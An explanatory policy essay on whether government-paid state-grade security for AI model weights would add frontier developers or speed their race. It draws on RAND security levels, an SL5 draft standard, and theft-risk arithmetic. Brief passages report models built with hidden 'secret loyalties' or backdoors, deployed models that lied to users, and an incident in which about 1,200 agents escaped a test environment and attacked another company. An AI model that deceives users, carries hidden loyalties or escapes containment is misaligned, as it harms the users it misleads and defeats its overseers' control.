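# Would government-subsidized security multiply frontier AI developers and speed up their race?

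## What state-grade security is and how a government could pay for it

A frontier developer trains artificial intelligence models that are at or near the most capable of their time. This training is expensive and produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Protecting them from a capable state's intelligence service requires isolated networks, purpose-built rooms, unusual hardware and closely vetted staff, and costs far more than the demanding but familiar corporate security needed to keep out criminals.

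A government could cover part of that cost through a security subsidy, which is any help that lowers a developer's cost of security, whether money, facilities, staff, vetting or testing. Supporters think a subsidy would keep frontier development open to more than a few rich companies. Critics expect that more developers would hold dangerous models, that they would race faster, or that the government would use its help to favour chosen companies. The dispute depends partly on what the security consists of, because a government can provide some parts much more easily than others.

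### What a thief gets from the weights

The expensive step is training, in which a developer runs vast amounts of data through thousands of chips and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Newer models have long overtaken both, but weights are still worth stealing because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture (its basic layout), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights themselves.

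The developer also loses control over how people use the model. A thief can remove its safety training, as Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, of a permanent leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

Stolen weights don't include the knowledge of how to build the next model. That knowledge is in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. Guarding weights therefore protects the current model better than it protects a developer's lead. It does nothing for an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

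### The five security levels

To compare defences, RAND researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
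|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, central management of encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
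| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that shield the weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

State-grade security means roughly SL4 and SL5 on RAND's scale. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. On SL5, some held that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A government that pays for SL5 would thus be buying protection whose worth specialists dispute. RAND defines the level cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to defeat most top-priority state operations.

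### What SL5 demands

The most detailed specification of state-grade security so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. They assume an attacker comparable to a team of 1,000 people working for years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and the use of a state's infrastructure. The draft covers only the measures that a developer must start years in advance.

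An SL5 developer works on a network with no connection to the outside world. The machines that touch the weights directly sit in weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated zones within that network. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should keep a thief from extracting the weights even if the other defences fail. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these restrictions may rule out spreading one training run across several sites, which developers do now. An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot program interactively there, though they may run looser experiments elsewhere on the closed network.

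Money alone helps least with hardware in the short run. The AI chips need a built-in identity, memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links to one another and protection against physical tampering. Chips on sale don't meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate its memory, and commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. Chip makers take years to add such features, so Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to press for them while the design can still be changed. A newcomer that buys few chips presumably has little influence over chip makers.

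The buildings follow the rules American intelligence agencies use to construct rooms for handling classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, shielding blocks stray radio signals, interlocking doors stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Only staff in the highest of five sensitivity tiers may enter the secure zone unescorted, and even they must have a second authorised person present. Critical operations on the weights need two people's approval. The Task Force regards this as the closest a private company can come to a government clearance, but leaves open whether it is strong enough.

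Daily operations also slow down. The developer screens outside data for hidden attacks in a staging area before using it, although nobody yet knows how to detect such attacks reliably. RAND also recommends routine device inspections, a continuous search for unknown software flaws, and a rule that security takes priority over keeping a service running.

A company may also not be able to sell access to a model secured at this level. RAND thought in 2024 that developers needed more research before they could serve customers under SL5, and a year later Thiergart asked whether they could keep serving models at all. The main case in the 2026 draft is a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns its return from internal use. A small entrant that relies on customers' fees would still need to sell access, even if a subsidy covered the building and the guards.

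### Where developers stand

Developers do not publish their security level. The closest substitute is an informal estimate that Thiergart gave in May 2025, based on contact with the companies. She thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few advanced ones had perhaps begun on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. She also recalled that an engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which most people regard as a leader in security. SL3 addresses this kind of insider threat.

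The 2026 draft's timetable suggests that SL5 is still well out of reach, though the draft does not rank companies. The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. In May 2025, Thiergart spoke of doing this within three years, ideally fewer, so the target date has not moved earlier.

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and gave no date for when it would be. It said that some of the work might take years and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to finish it. This last point matters most for the case for a subsidy. If it holds, even a very rich company cannot get SL5 with money alone, and access depends on which companies the government helps and on what terms.

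### The forms a subsidy can take

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* sets out the most ambitious plan. Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, wrote the essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It argues that companies left alone will underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a breach, and because each fears falling behind if it spends on security and its rivals do not. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime does the company no harm in peacetime. The essay proposes a national effort over two to three years, led from the White House, to develop the tools for SL5 without requiring anyone to use them yet.

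*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), describes a more modest set of options. The researchers interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. One chapter covers voluntary cooperation between government and developers. Of the four approaches they compare, they rate this one among the least burdensome but the lowest for security, since companies choose what to adopt. Much of the help they describe already exists for defence contractors, ports or power companies, but for frontier developers it was mostly a proposal in 2025.

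A grant or tax credit for security spending would be the simplest subsidy. Thiergart suggested direct funding, and also cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a given security level. These were only ideas raised in a talk, with no scheme to implement them. Cheaper electricity is worth more to companies that use more of it, so it would probably help the largest developers more than newcomers. Nevo would instead spend public money on research, shared tools, and bringing the government's own anti-tampering technology into commercial chip design.

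**Research and standards** are the easiest form of support to share, because one developer can use a published method without leaving less for others. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security guidance, and found that the guidance had gaps in newer areas, such as limits on how fast weights can leave a system. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to fill those gaps, with public money for prototypes and large-scale trials. The agency had already started a pilot scheme for drafting AI standards faster. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs programmes on rewriting insecure code and on proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. Nevo proposes a branch of that work for frontier AI.

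In **penetration testing**, government specialists attack a developer's systems, with permission, to find weak points. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers such tests free to public and private organisations, and the National Security Agency (NSA) can test defence contractors. Government teams can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign services work. They can also stay longer than commercial testers, who typically spend two or three months; one CISA exercise against a federal agency lasted eight. Mitch and colleagues propose extending the free service to American frontier developers, but they also report staff shortages and cuts to CISA's testers in early 2025, and say companies would probably be reluctant to let the government into their networks. Nevo proposes going much further, with quarterly attacks by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA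 that would use unpublished software flaws and physical break-ins.

**Staff vetting.** A private employer cannot search an intelligence agency's files, but the government already does so for some industries. Port workers undergo identity, criminal and terrorism checks, and a similar programme for chemical plants, which has since expired, found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access. Mitch and colleagues describe three options for AI developers. The government could grant full security clearances, which only American citizens can hold. It could run a tailored background check, which might cover foreigners but would need new legal authority. Or it could screen names that a company submits and return a pass or fail. Thiergart thinks clearances suit the industry badly because they take too long and many of its technical staff are not citizens. The agency that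 conducts them already had a backlog.

**Threat intelligence** was the form of government help furthest along by 2025. The NSA had opened an AI Security Center in 2023, aimed at defence contractors, and CISA had run exercises with AI companies and written a guide to sharing information about attacks. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a dedicated centre through which AI companies and the government would exchange warnings. It is less clear whether more information makes anyone safer. Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that what the government sends is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies send it. A small company with few security staff would gain least from more warnings.

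**Government-run secure computing.** In his boldest suggestion, Nevo proposes that the state build the data centre itself. After a feasibility study, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would set up small prototypes that run models but don't train them. These could also take in a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale SL5 sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as contractors run the national laboratories. Of the forms of support, this one could change the most for an entrant, because a developer would no longer have to finance walls, guards and special hardware before training anything. It would also give the state the most say over who gets in.

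### The chain in dispute

Nevo aims to protect the AI systems on which the United States depends, and Mitch and colleagues write about strengthening the security of frontier developers. Neither plan sets out to increase the number of developers. The claim that a subsidy would do so depends on several further steps. The subsidy lowers the cost of security, which lets in companies that would otherwise have stayed out. Each entrant trains a model and keeps a copy, which makes it a weight holder, an organisation that can lose a frontier model to a thief. It also becomes a rival to existing developers.

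Supporters of shared security agree that subsidies would bring in new developers, and they welcome this. They deny that having more companies hold model weights would add much danger, since each new company would be protected from the start. Those who worry about theft accept every step in the chain and think the last one is decisive, because each additional organisation with a copy of model weights gives thieves another chance, however good the protection. Others worry more that additional rivals would lead to more racing, which means developing faster, or with less care, than a company would without a rival. People who fear national champions, companies that a government supports in preference to their domestic rivals, dispute an early step in the chain. They expect officials to help only a favoured few, so the cost would fall for those companies and the field would stay as narrow as before,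 or get narrower.

The argument depends most on the assumption that cheaper security would bring in more developers, which is far from obvious. A company that cannot afford chips or researchers will stay out however cheap security becomes, and in that case neither the hopes for a wider field nor the fears about a crowded one have much basis. The answer also depends on what would happen without the subsidy. Today a developer may train a frontier model with weak protection, so help with security might change which developers are secure more than how many enter. A security requirement would be a binding rule that a developer must reach a stated level of protection before it trains or holds a model. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules might shut out smaller companies, and under such a requirement the subsidy could keep those companies in the field.

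## The view that shared security would keep the frontier open to more developers

People who want the government to help smaller developers with security start from a worry about rules, which Mitch and colleagues partly share. Mitch and colleagues think governments have good reasons to demand strong protection for frontier models, but warn that overly strict standards may favour companies with ample resources, keep smaller ones out of the market and so weaken competition. They did not measure how many companies a strict rule would exclude. They offer the warning as a reason to design rules carefully, and do not conclude that the state should pay.

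Much of the cost of a secure building, an isolated network and vetted staff is the same whatever a company's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that state-grade security cost $500 million a year. That would be 1 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, and half of revenue for one earning $1 billion.

Regulators usually deal with this through proportionality, which means fitting the requirements to each company's risk and capacity to comply. This works for a small company with a modest model, but not for one with a frontier model, because a thief gains as much from its weights as from a much larger rival's. The risk justifies the strictest standard, but the company can't afford to meet it. The regulator can then relax the standard, lose the company, or find someone else to pay, and supporters of a subsidy choose the last. Of the four approaches that Mitch and colleagues compare,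 binding government standards could provide the most security but put the heaviest burden on industry. Public provision is meant to achieve that security while easing the burden on the companies least able to bear it.

### Why several projects might be better than one

Some policy plans would instead have the government merge all Western frontier projects, or close all but the leader, partly because thieves would have fewer systems to attack. Davidson and Hadshar examine the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 Forethought research note revised in March 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They call the industry centralised if a single project does all the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Three closely regulated companies would still count as several projects.

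They respond to the security argument by saying that a government could protect more than one project. It could provide the security itself or require companies to pay for their own, which they might well do given how much money AGI would bring in. Research might also make strong security cheaper. In the online discussion of the note, one of the authors expected that the US government could bring two to five projects to SL4, and maybe SL5. Neither author claims expertise in security, and they add that inspectors might struggle to check whether companies meet a high standard.

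A commenter objected that the group would be only as secure as its weakest member. The author replied that several projects need only be secure enough, given the danger of the models and the risk people will accept, and don't have to match the security of a single project. The reply is fair, but it depends on a threshold that nobody has set, and the author admitted that working it out would be hard.

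If several projects can be secure enough, preventing theft no longer requires a merger, and a merger's other effects matter more. Davidson and Hadshar worry most that it would concentrate power. Rival developers employ many of the people who can tell when a competitor is misbehaving, and those rivals gain by exposing it. A merger would put those people inside the organisation that most needs watching. The government would also become a weaker outside check. The president has limited time, so officials would work more closely with a single project than with any one of five. The project would gain government resources, but it and the government would each lose some independence from the other.

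A single project could also more easily build models with **secret loyalties**, Davidson and Hadshar's term for hidden biases towards the interests of a developer or a small group. Such a model might give advice that subtly favours the group, or contain a backdoor that only the group can use. With fewer independent experts examining the models, the group would be less likely to be caught. Davidson and Hadshar think this raises the chance of a coup and, at the extreme, of a permanent dictatorship. They concede in a footnote that rivalry could also help the plotters, since a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse for skipping the checks that would catch them.

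Under a monopoly, everyone else would probably get less use of the technology as well. Competing companies have to sell good products soon and cheaply, or customers go elsewhere. A monopolist could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself. One commenter suggested that equal rivals might also decline to sell. In the commenter's example, a company spends $10 million to set up a service and earns $100 million if it is the only seller, but if several companies sell, the price falls to the cost of running the model and each loses the $10 million. An author doubted that this would last, because any one of the companies could start selling, and the commenter came to think it unlikely too.

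Good design might address some of these dangers. A single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar it from political lobbying or from investing in the media. The authors object that a government can reverse such policies, whereas companies with real rivals have to compete to survive, and they have seen no plan that looks nearly robust enough. They do take seriously a project that would only pre-train models and test their safety, then share models close to its best with private companies. Many companies would then sell advanced AI even though only one project trained it, so wide access does not strictly require many frontier developers.

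### Races to the top

Rivalry also gives companies a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Davidson and Hadshar reply that it can sometimes have the opposite effect, which they call a race to the top. Companies may look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, or build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. The two don't know whether these pressures would outweigh the pressure to hurry, but they expect a partial offset and think regulation could deal with much of the rest.

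A commenter replied that there had been no race to the top on safety "in any way" over the previous year. Developers had shared little safety research that others could apply to products, because sharing it would give competitors valuable secrets. Most had published policies for managing the risks of stronger models, but the commenter found these weak, and some frontier developers had none.

One commenter answered that a single responsible company might be enough to change everyone's behaviour. It could share a reliable method for making advanced AI do what people intend, show by experiment that ordinary training produces models that seek power, or prove that careful development can be profitable, which would leave its rivals without an excuse. The commenter gave the shared method, if it came about, a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk, compared with 30 per cent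 for the experimental result and 20 per cent for the proof of profitability, but doubted that companies would give up their secrets voluntarily.

The exchange resumed some months later, after several companies had released models that plainly lied to users. Customers kept using these models because they were more capable, and the commenter admitted to doing the same. The author agreed that this weakened the hope that customers would reward safety, but thought it only slightly strengthened the case for a government-led project, which would probably do little better by default. The author was also more worried about racing by then, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

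Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal risks, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called on 12 September 2026 for the industry to slow down until safety research catches up. His first step was to place independent evaluators inside companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call the same day. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who endorsed some version of it within hours.

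A public scare may have done more than competition for customers to make chief executives rush to support a rival's safety proposal, though their response looks something like a race to the top. Amodei was reacting partly to an incident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Because the companies need permission to agree on a slower pace, their support for the proposal is poor evidence that competition alone will make them careful.

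### The doubts that Davidson and Hadshar list

The note's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident a merger would be good. Its best guess, that a merger would probably do more harm than good, comes with a list of ways it could be wrong:

- Good enough security may be possible for one project and impossible for several.
- Regulation may do little to restrain racing among Western companies, since good rules are hard to write for such a young field.
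- China may respond to a merger less strongly than the authors expect.
- Someone may devise a robust way for a single project to sell its services widely and guard against a coup.
- The danger of AI taking over, or of world-ending technology spreading, may outweigh the danger of concentrated power.
- A good single project may be easier to achieve in practice than a good version of several.
- A merger may be more or less inevitable.

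The fifth doubt probably matters most to readers who fear AI itself more than the people who control it. The authors put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10 per cent, which is lower than many other estimates, and they had not modelled how the two dangers compare. A commenter argued that their whole case depended on this low figure. One author replied that the benefit of a merger would be unclear even if the figure were much higher, because a merger might worsen the race with China.

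The sixth doubt is also a problem for supporters of a subsidy. Davidson and Hadshar think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement, one project or several, matters more than the choice between them. A good version of either needs a competent US government to run the project or regulate the developers. An administration that couldn't run one project well might also struggle to protect five.

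### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Smaller companies have made a related complaint about a different kind of rule. In July 2026, while Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to the Trump administration on behalf of startups (179 according to *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the dispute, and more than 200 according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*). The group argued that losing access to foreign models would weaken American startups and create a monopoly among AI giants. Two days later, a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter opposing "premature restrictions" on open weights, saying these would concentrate capability in a few providers. The coalition grew from 25 companies to more than 270 in two weeks.

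Many of the signatories have money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many backers want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI also signed. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains if many companies build AI in many places. The letters are therefore better evidence of what companies think is in their interest than of how the rules would affect competition.

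Anthropic did not sign. Amodei denied ever asking for a ban and proposed tighter export controls on chips, mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more expensive one. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* replied that these measures favour whoever already owns the computing power. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* went further and accused the company of using safety to keep control of the technology. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary on antitrust law, makes the more specific charge that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model can pass it.

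Anthropic's own legislative plan partly addresses critics' fear that federal rules would exclude developers from the frontier. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the plan would cover only companies that train very large models and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A startup that adapts someone else's model would be exempt, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier might be covered, since its research spending could pass $1 billion before it had many customers. The exclusion critics fear is still a prediction, because mandatory federal proposals had not become law as of late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the emerging requirements.

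Competition authorities have said less than the critics. The US Federal Trade Commission recognised that open models can benefit competition (Venzke 2024, *NTIA's Balanced Approach*), but it also warned companies against "open-washing", or misrepresenting how open their AI is. Its recognition of that benefit supports openness in general, but does not show that the cost of guarding weights keeps companies out.

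A security subsidy is of little use to an open-weight developer, which has no secret weights to protect, and a security requirement could hurt it badly. If the law required SL5 for every model above a certain capability level, no one could publish those models, and a free place in a government data centre would not make up for that. Shared security helps small developers that want to keep their weights private, but many of the companies complaining in 2026 wanted to download, adapt or sell models that someone else had published.

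### Trading legal protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, tries to serve both groups. The leading American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal provision that would let them cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models, without facing liability as competitors acting together. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, who wrote the paper, would grant it on the condition that developers using it release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions have passed independent risk evaluations.

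They think the schedule matters because American open releases are now voluntary and irregular, so other companies can't plan around them. Developers that want a model they can download and modify increasingly start with Chinese ones, largely because of price. Any company with servers can host an open model, and competition among hosts pushes the price of using it towards the cost of computing. Regular American releases would bring the same competition to American models.

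Small companies would thus get better models to build on without training or guarding a frontier model themselves. The leading developers would still have the best models, and pooling their defences might make them harder to displace. Gupta and his co-authors accept this because they want wider competition below the frontier. Their plan also depends heavily on the evaluations, because a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. If an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, better security at the developer's own site will not keep the released weights from being misused.

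### From several developers to a subsidy

Davidson and Hadshar's case for several developers doesn't show that a subsidy would produce them. They do point out that if AGI revenue is more than twice the cost of training, there is room for two projects, because each can cover its cost with half the revenue. More generally, if total revenue is *R* and each project costs *C*, the market has room for about *R*/*C* equal projects. Security adds a cost *S* per project, lowering the number to *R*/(*C* + *S*), and a full subsidy brings it back to *R*/*C*.

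If projects equally share a total revenue of 110, and each spends 20 on training and 5 on security, there is room for four projects, and a full security subsidy makes room for a fifth. If security costs only 1, there is room for five with or without the subsidy. Paying for security therefore brings in new developers only if security is a large enough part of what stops them. This holds even though real companies don't share a market equally and competition can change the total revenue.

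The subsidy could be valuable even if it brought in no new developers. The four chief executives named in the September pacing call run four separate companies, which is already within the range of two to five projects that one of the authors thought the government could protect. If even a rich developer needs the government's help to reach SL5, as RAND thought likely, that help might keep the existing companies secure enough that no president feels compelled to merge them. Davidson and Hadshar's argument supports this use of public security best. It gives much less support to a programme meant to raise the number of developers to ten, which the author who preferred two projects to six would presumably oppose.

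## The view that every added developer is another target for theft

People who worry about theft distinguish sharply between protecting existing developers and helping new ones reach the frontier. They may grant that a government could guard each company well, but they object that a thief has to succeed only once, against any of the companies, and that nobody can take back the stolen copy. Each new developer that holds model weights also adds people who could leak something in conversation or turn out to be spies, as a commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note pointed out.

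*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises a similar worry. One of the three parts of its strategy is nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments try to do with the ingredients of nuclear and biological weapons. A thief may also be more dangerous than someone who downloads a published model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, notes that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and that a thief would not face the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that restrain a developer.

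### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose every holder has the same chance *p* of losing its weights in a given year, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. A single holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. All *n* holders get through it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured *p*, the annual chance that a frontier developer's weights are stolen, so the 5 per cent used here is only an illustration. At that rate, the chance that at least one developer loses its weights in a year is 14.3 per cent with three developers and 33.7 per cent with eight. Over five years, those chances rise to 54 per cent and 87 per cent. For eight developers to be as safe as three, better protection would have to cut the annual risk at each from 5 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. While the risks are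 small, the combined risk is close to the number of developers, *n*, times *p*, so a subsidy that doubles the number of developers has to roughly halve the risk at each to keep the combined risk the same.

This argument differs slightly from the weakest-link argument, although people often confuse the two. If there is one thief, who tries only the easiest company, the total risk is the risk at that company. Eight companies at 5 per cent each are then no worse than three, and a new company adds risk only if it is easier to rob than all the others. The formula fits better when there are several thieves, or when one has the patience and staff to try every company, as a large intelligence service does.

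The truth probably lies between the two, partly because developers buy similar chips and software. A shared flaw makes it more likely that several developers lose their weights in the same year. For a given *p*, it also makes it less likely that at least one loses its weights in any one year, because the thefts are concentrated in fewer years.

Real developers also differ in how well they protect themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have publicly committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

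Suppose three developers each face a 5 per cent risk of theft, and a fourth, which will train its model with or without a subsidy, faces 20 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is 31.4 per cent. If a subsidy cuts the fourth developer's risk to 5 per cent, that chance falls to 18.5 per cent. The same subsidy could then draw in three more companies, each at 5 per cent, and the chance would rise to 30.2 per cent, still slightly below the original figure. An eighth developer at the same risk would raise it to 33.7 per cent.

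So the objection applies mainly to a programme that attracts companies which would otherwise have stayed out, and much less to one that mostly reaches companies already training models. Thiergart estimates that most frontier developers were only finishing SL2 in 2025, which suggests that their security had plenty of room to improve.

### One building for every tenant

The calculation changes if the government houses several developers in a secure data centre of the kind Nevo proposes. Each tenant's own risk should fall, but the tenants also depend on the same administrators and the same defences, and one failure there could expose all of them. Let *q* be the chance that a tenant loses its weights through some weakness of its own, and *c* the chance that the shared facility fails. The chance of at least one theft becomes:

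1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

With eight tenants, a *q* of 1 per cent and a *c* of 3 per cent, the result is 10.5 per cent. That is less than a third of the figure for eight separate companies at 5 per cent, and also less than the figure for three. The table shows that other measures look less favourable. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Average number of models stolen | Chance of losing every model |
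|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate companies, 5% each | 14.3% | 0.15 | About 0.01% |
| Eight separate companies, 5% each | 33.7% | 0.40 | Practically zero |
| Eight tenants, 1% each, plus a 3% shared risk | 10.5% | 0.32 | 3% |

Sharing a building cuts the chance of any theft by more than two-thirds, but it cuts the average number of stolen models by only a fifth, because a failure of the facility loses all eight models at once. If *c* rises above about 4 per cent, the shared building loses more models on average than eight separate companies. Above about 7 per cent, a theft is also more likely there than among three separate companies.

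The right measure depends on the threat. A terrorist group with one frontier model gains little from seven more like it, so the first column matters most for proliferation. A government that wants to keep its whole industry ahead of a rival should care more about the last column, particularly if the developers have different strengths. It should also expect *c* to be higher than for a building with a single tenant, since eight frontier models in one place would justify a much larger operation to steal them.

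Government agencies have lost very sensitive material before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen records on about 21.5 million people, most of whom had gone through background investigations. This is a problem for any plan in which the state vets developers' staff, because the vetting files could also be stolen.

The CIA's loss of its hacking tools is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights. A former CIA programmer passed the tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in 2017. An internal review found that the agency noticed the loss only then, about a year after it happened, and might still not have known if a foreign state had taken the tools without publishing them. Neither system was built to the SL5 draft's specification, so we can't calculate *c* from these two cases, but they make it hard to assume that *c* is negligible just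 because the government runs the facility.

### Whether fewer projects make a smaller target

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar ask whether merging all the projects would make theft harder. They accept that a merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. They think a single project would be more secure, all else equal.

Their first reservation concerns the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker might get in. Some of these, such as security systems, increase with the number of projects, while others, such as employees and buildings, increase with the projects' total size. A large enough single project could therefore have a bigger attack surface than several small ones.

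A commenter objected to this comparison, arguing that with the same total staff and money, a merged project should have a smaller attack surface than three companies because it would have to check one set of software libraries instead of three somewhat different ones. One of the authors replied that the total would not stay the same. In the author's example, the government merges three companies of 100 employees each to beat China and adds a lot of money, and the project ends up with 1,000 people instead of 300.

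The formula for holders also applies to employees. If each employee had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a successful spy (again an invented figure), the chance of having at least one would be 3 per cent with 300 employees and 9.5 per cent with 1,000. The commenter is right if a merger only pools existing resources, and the author is right if it comes with a crash programme.

Neither case quite matches a subsidy, which adds developers to an industry that stays divided. An entrant always brings a new security system that can fail. But it may add fewer people than it seems to, since it will hire many of its researchers from existing developers. Insider risk depends on how many people can get near the weights, and the SL5 draft severely restricts that number. A small, strictly run entrant might therefore add less insider risk than an established company adds by expanding.

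The second reservation is that a single project might provoke more serious attacks sooner, before its defences are ready. Under the earlier assumptions, three companies that each have a 5 per cent risk of theft are together as risky as a single project with a 14.3 per cent risk. A merger would stop helping if the extra attention nearly tripled the risk at the one remaining target, and nobody knows whether it would. The same reasoning suggests that extra developers add somewhat less risk than the formula implies, because a foreign intelligence service has to divide a limited number of skilled people among more targets.

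The commenter doubted that earlier attacks were a problem, and thought it better to ask what an attack costs and how much harm it would do. In the commenter's view, stealing a model would do little harm before models are dangerous or able to speed up AI research. The author agreed that early models would be weaker, but was not confident that strong security would be in place before models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

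Later events support this view. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by late 2026 Anthropic was offering its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive security work. A thief who took such a model would have something its own developer considered too risky to sell to everyone, and state-grade security was still some years away.

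The note's most useful point for a subsidy is its distinction between China and other thieves. Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to do more to reduce the number of groups able to steal weights than to stop China from stealing them. The commenter didn't see why, since harder targets should discourage China as well. The author conceded that they would, all else equal, but expected a smaller effect on China because it is more competent than other thieves, already has more to gain, and might conclude from a merger that it could not reach AGI first without stealing.

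If that is right, *p* depends on the attacker. Good protection might bring it close to zero for criminals and weaker states at every subsidised company, so having eight companies rather than three would add little risk from them. For the most capable states, *p* may stay well above zero however much is spent, so each extra company would add a significant risk of theft. A subsidy that paid only for SL3 or SL4 could leave the country safer from criminals and weaker states but, if it brought in many entrants, more exposed to the most capable states.

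### The record of theft

There is little evidence for estimating *p*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, although the report mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. RAND's one or two leaks differ because the weights spread after the companies had shared them with selected outsiders.

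No confirmed theft seems to have come to light since then either, but a few years without one is weak evidence of safety. Suppose five developers had each held frontier weights for three years. If each developer's true risk were 5 per cent a year, there would still be a 46 per cent chance of seeing no theft. Even at 18 per cent a year, the chance would be about one in twenty. This also assumes that victims notice thefts and admit to them. As the CIA's experience shows, a theft by a competent intelligence service that wants the weights for its own use may never be confirmed.

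The closest thing to a new case is an October 2026 arrest, which concerned conversations rather than model weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 allegedly hid a recorder in a conference room where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. He was not authorized to attend meetings there. OpenAI found the device about two days after it appeared.

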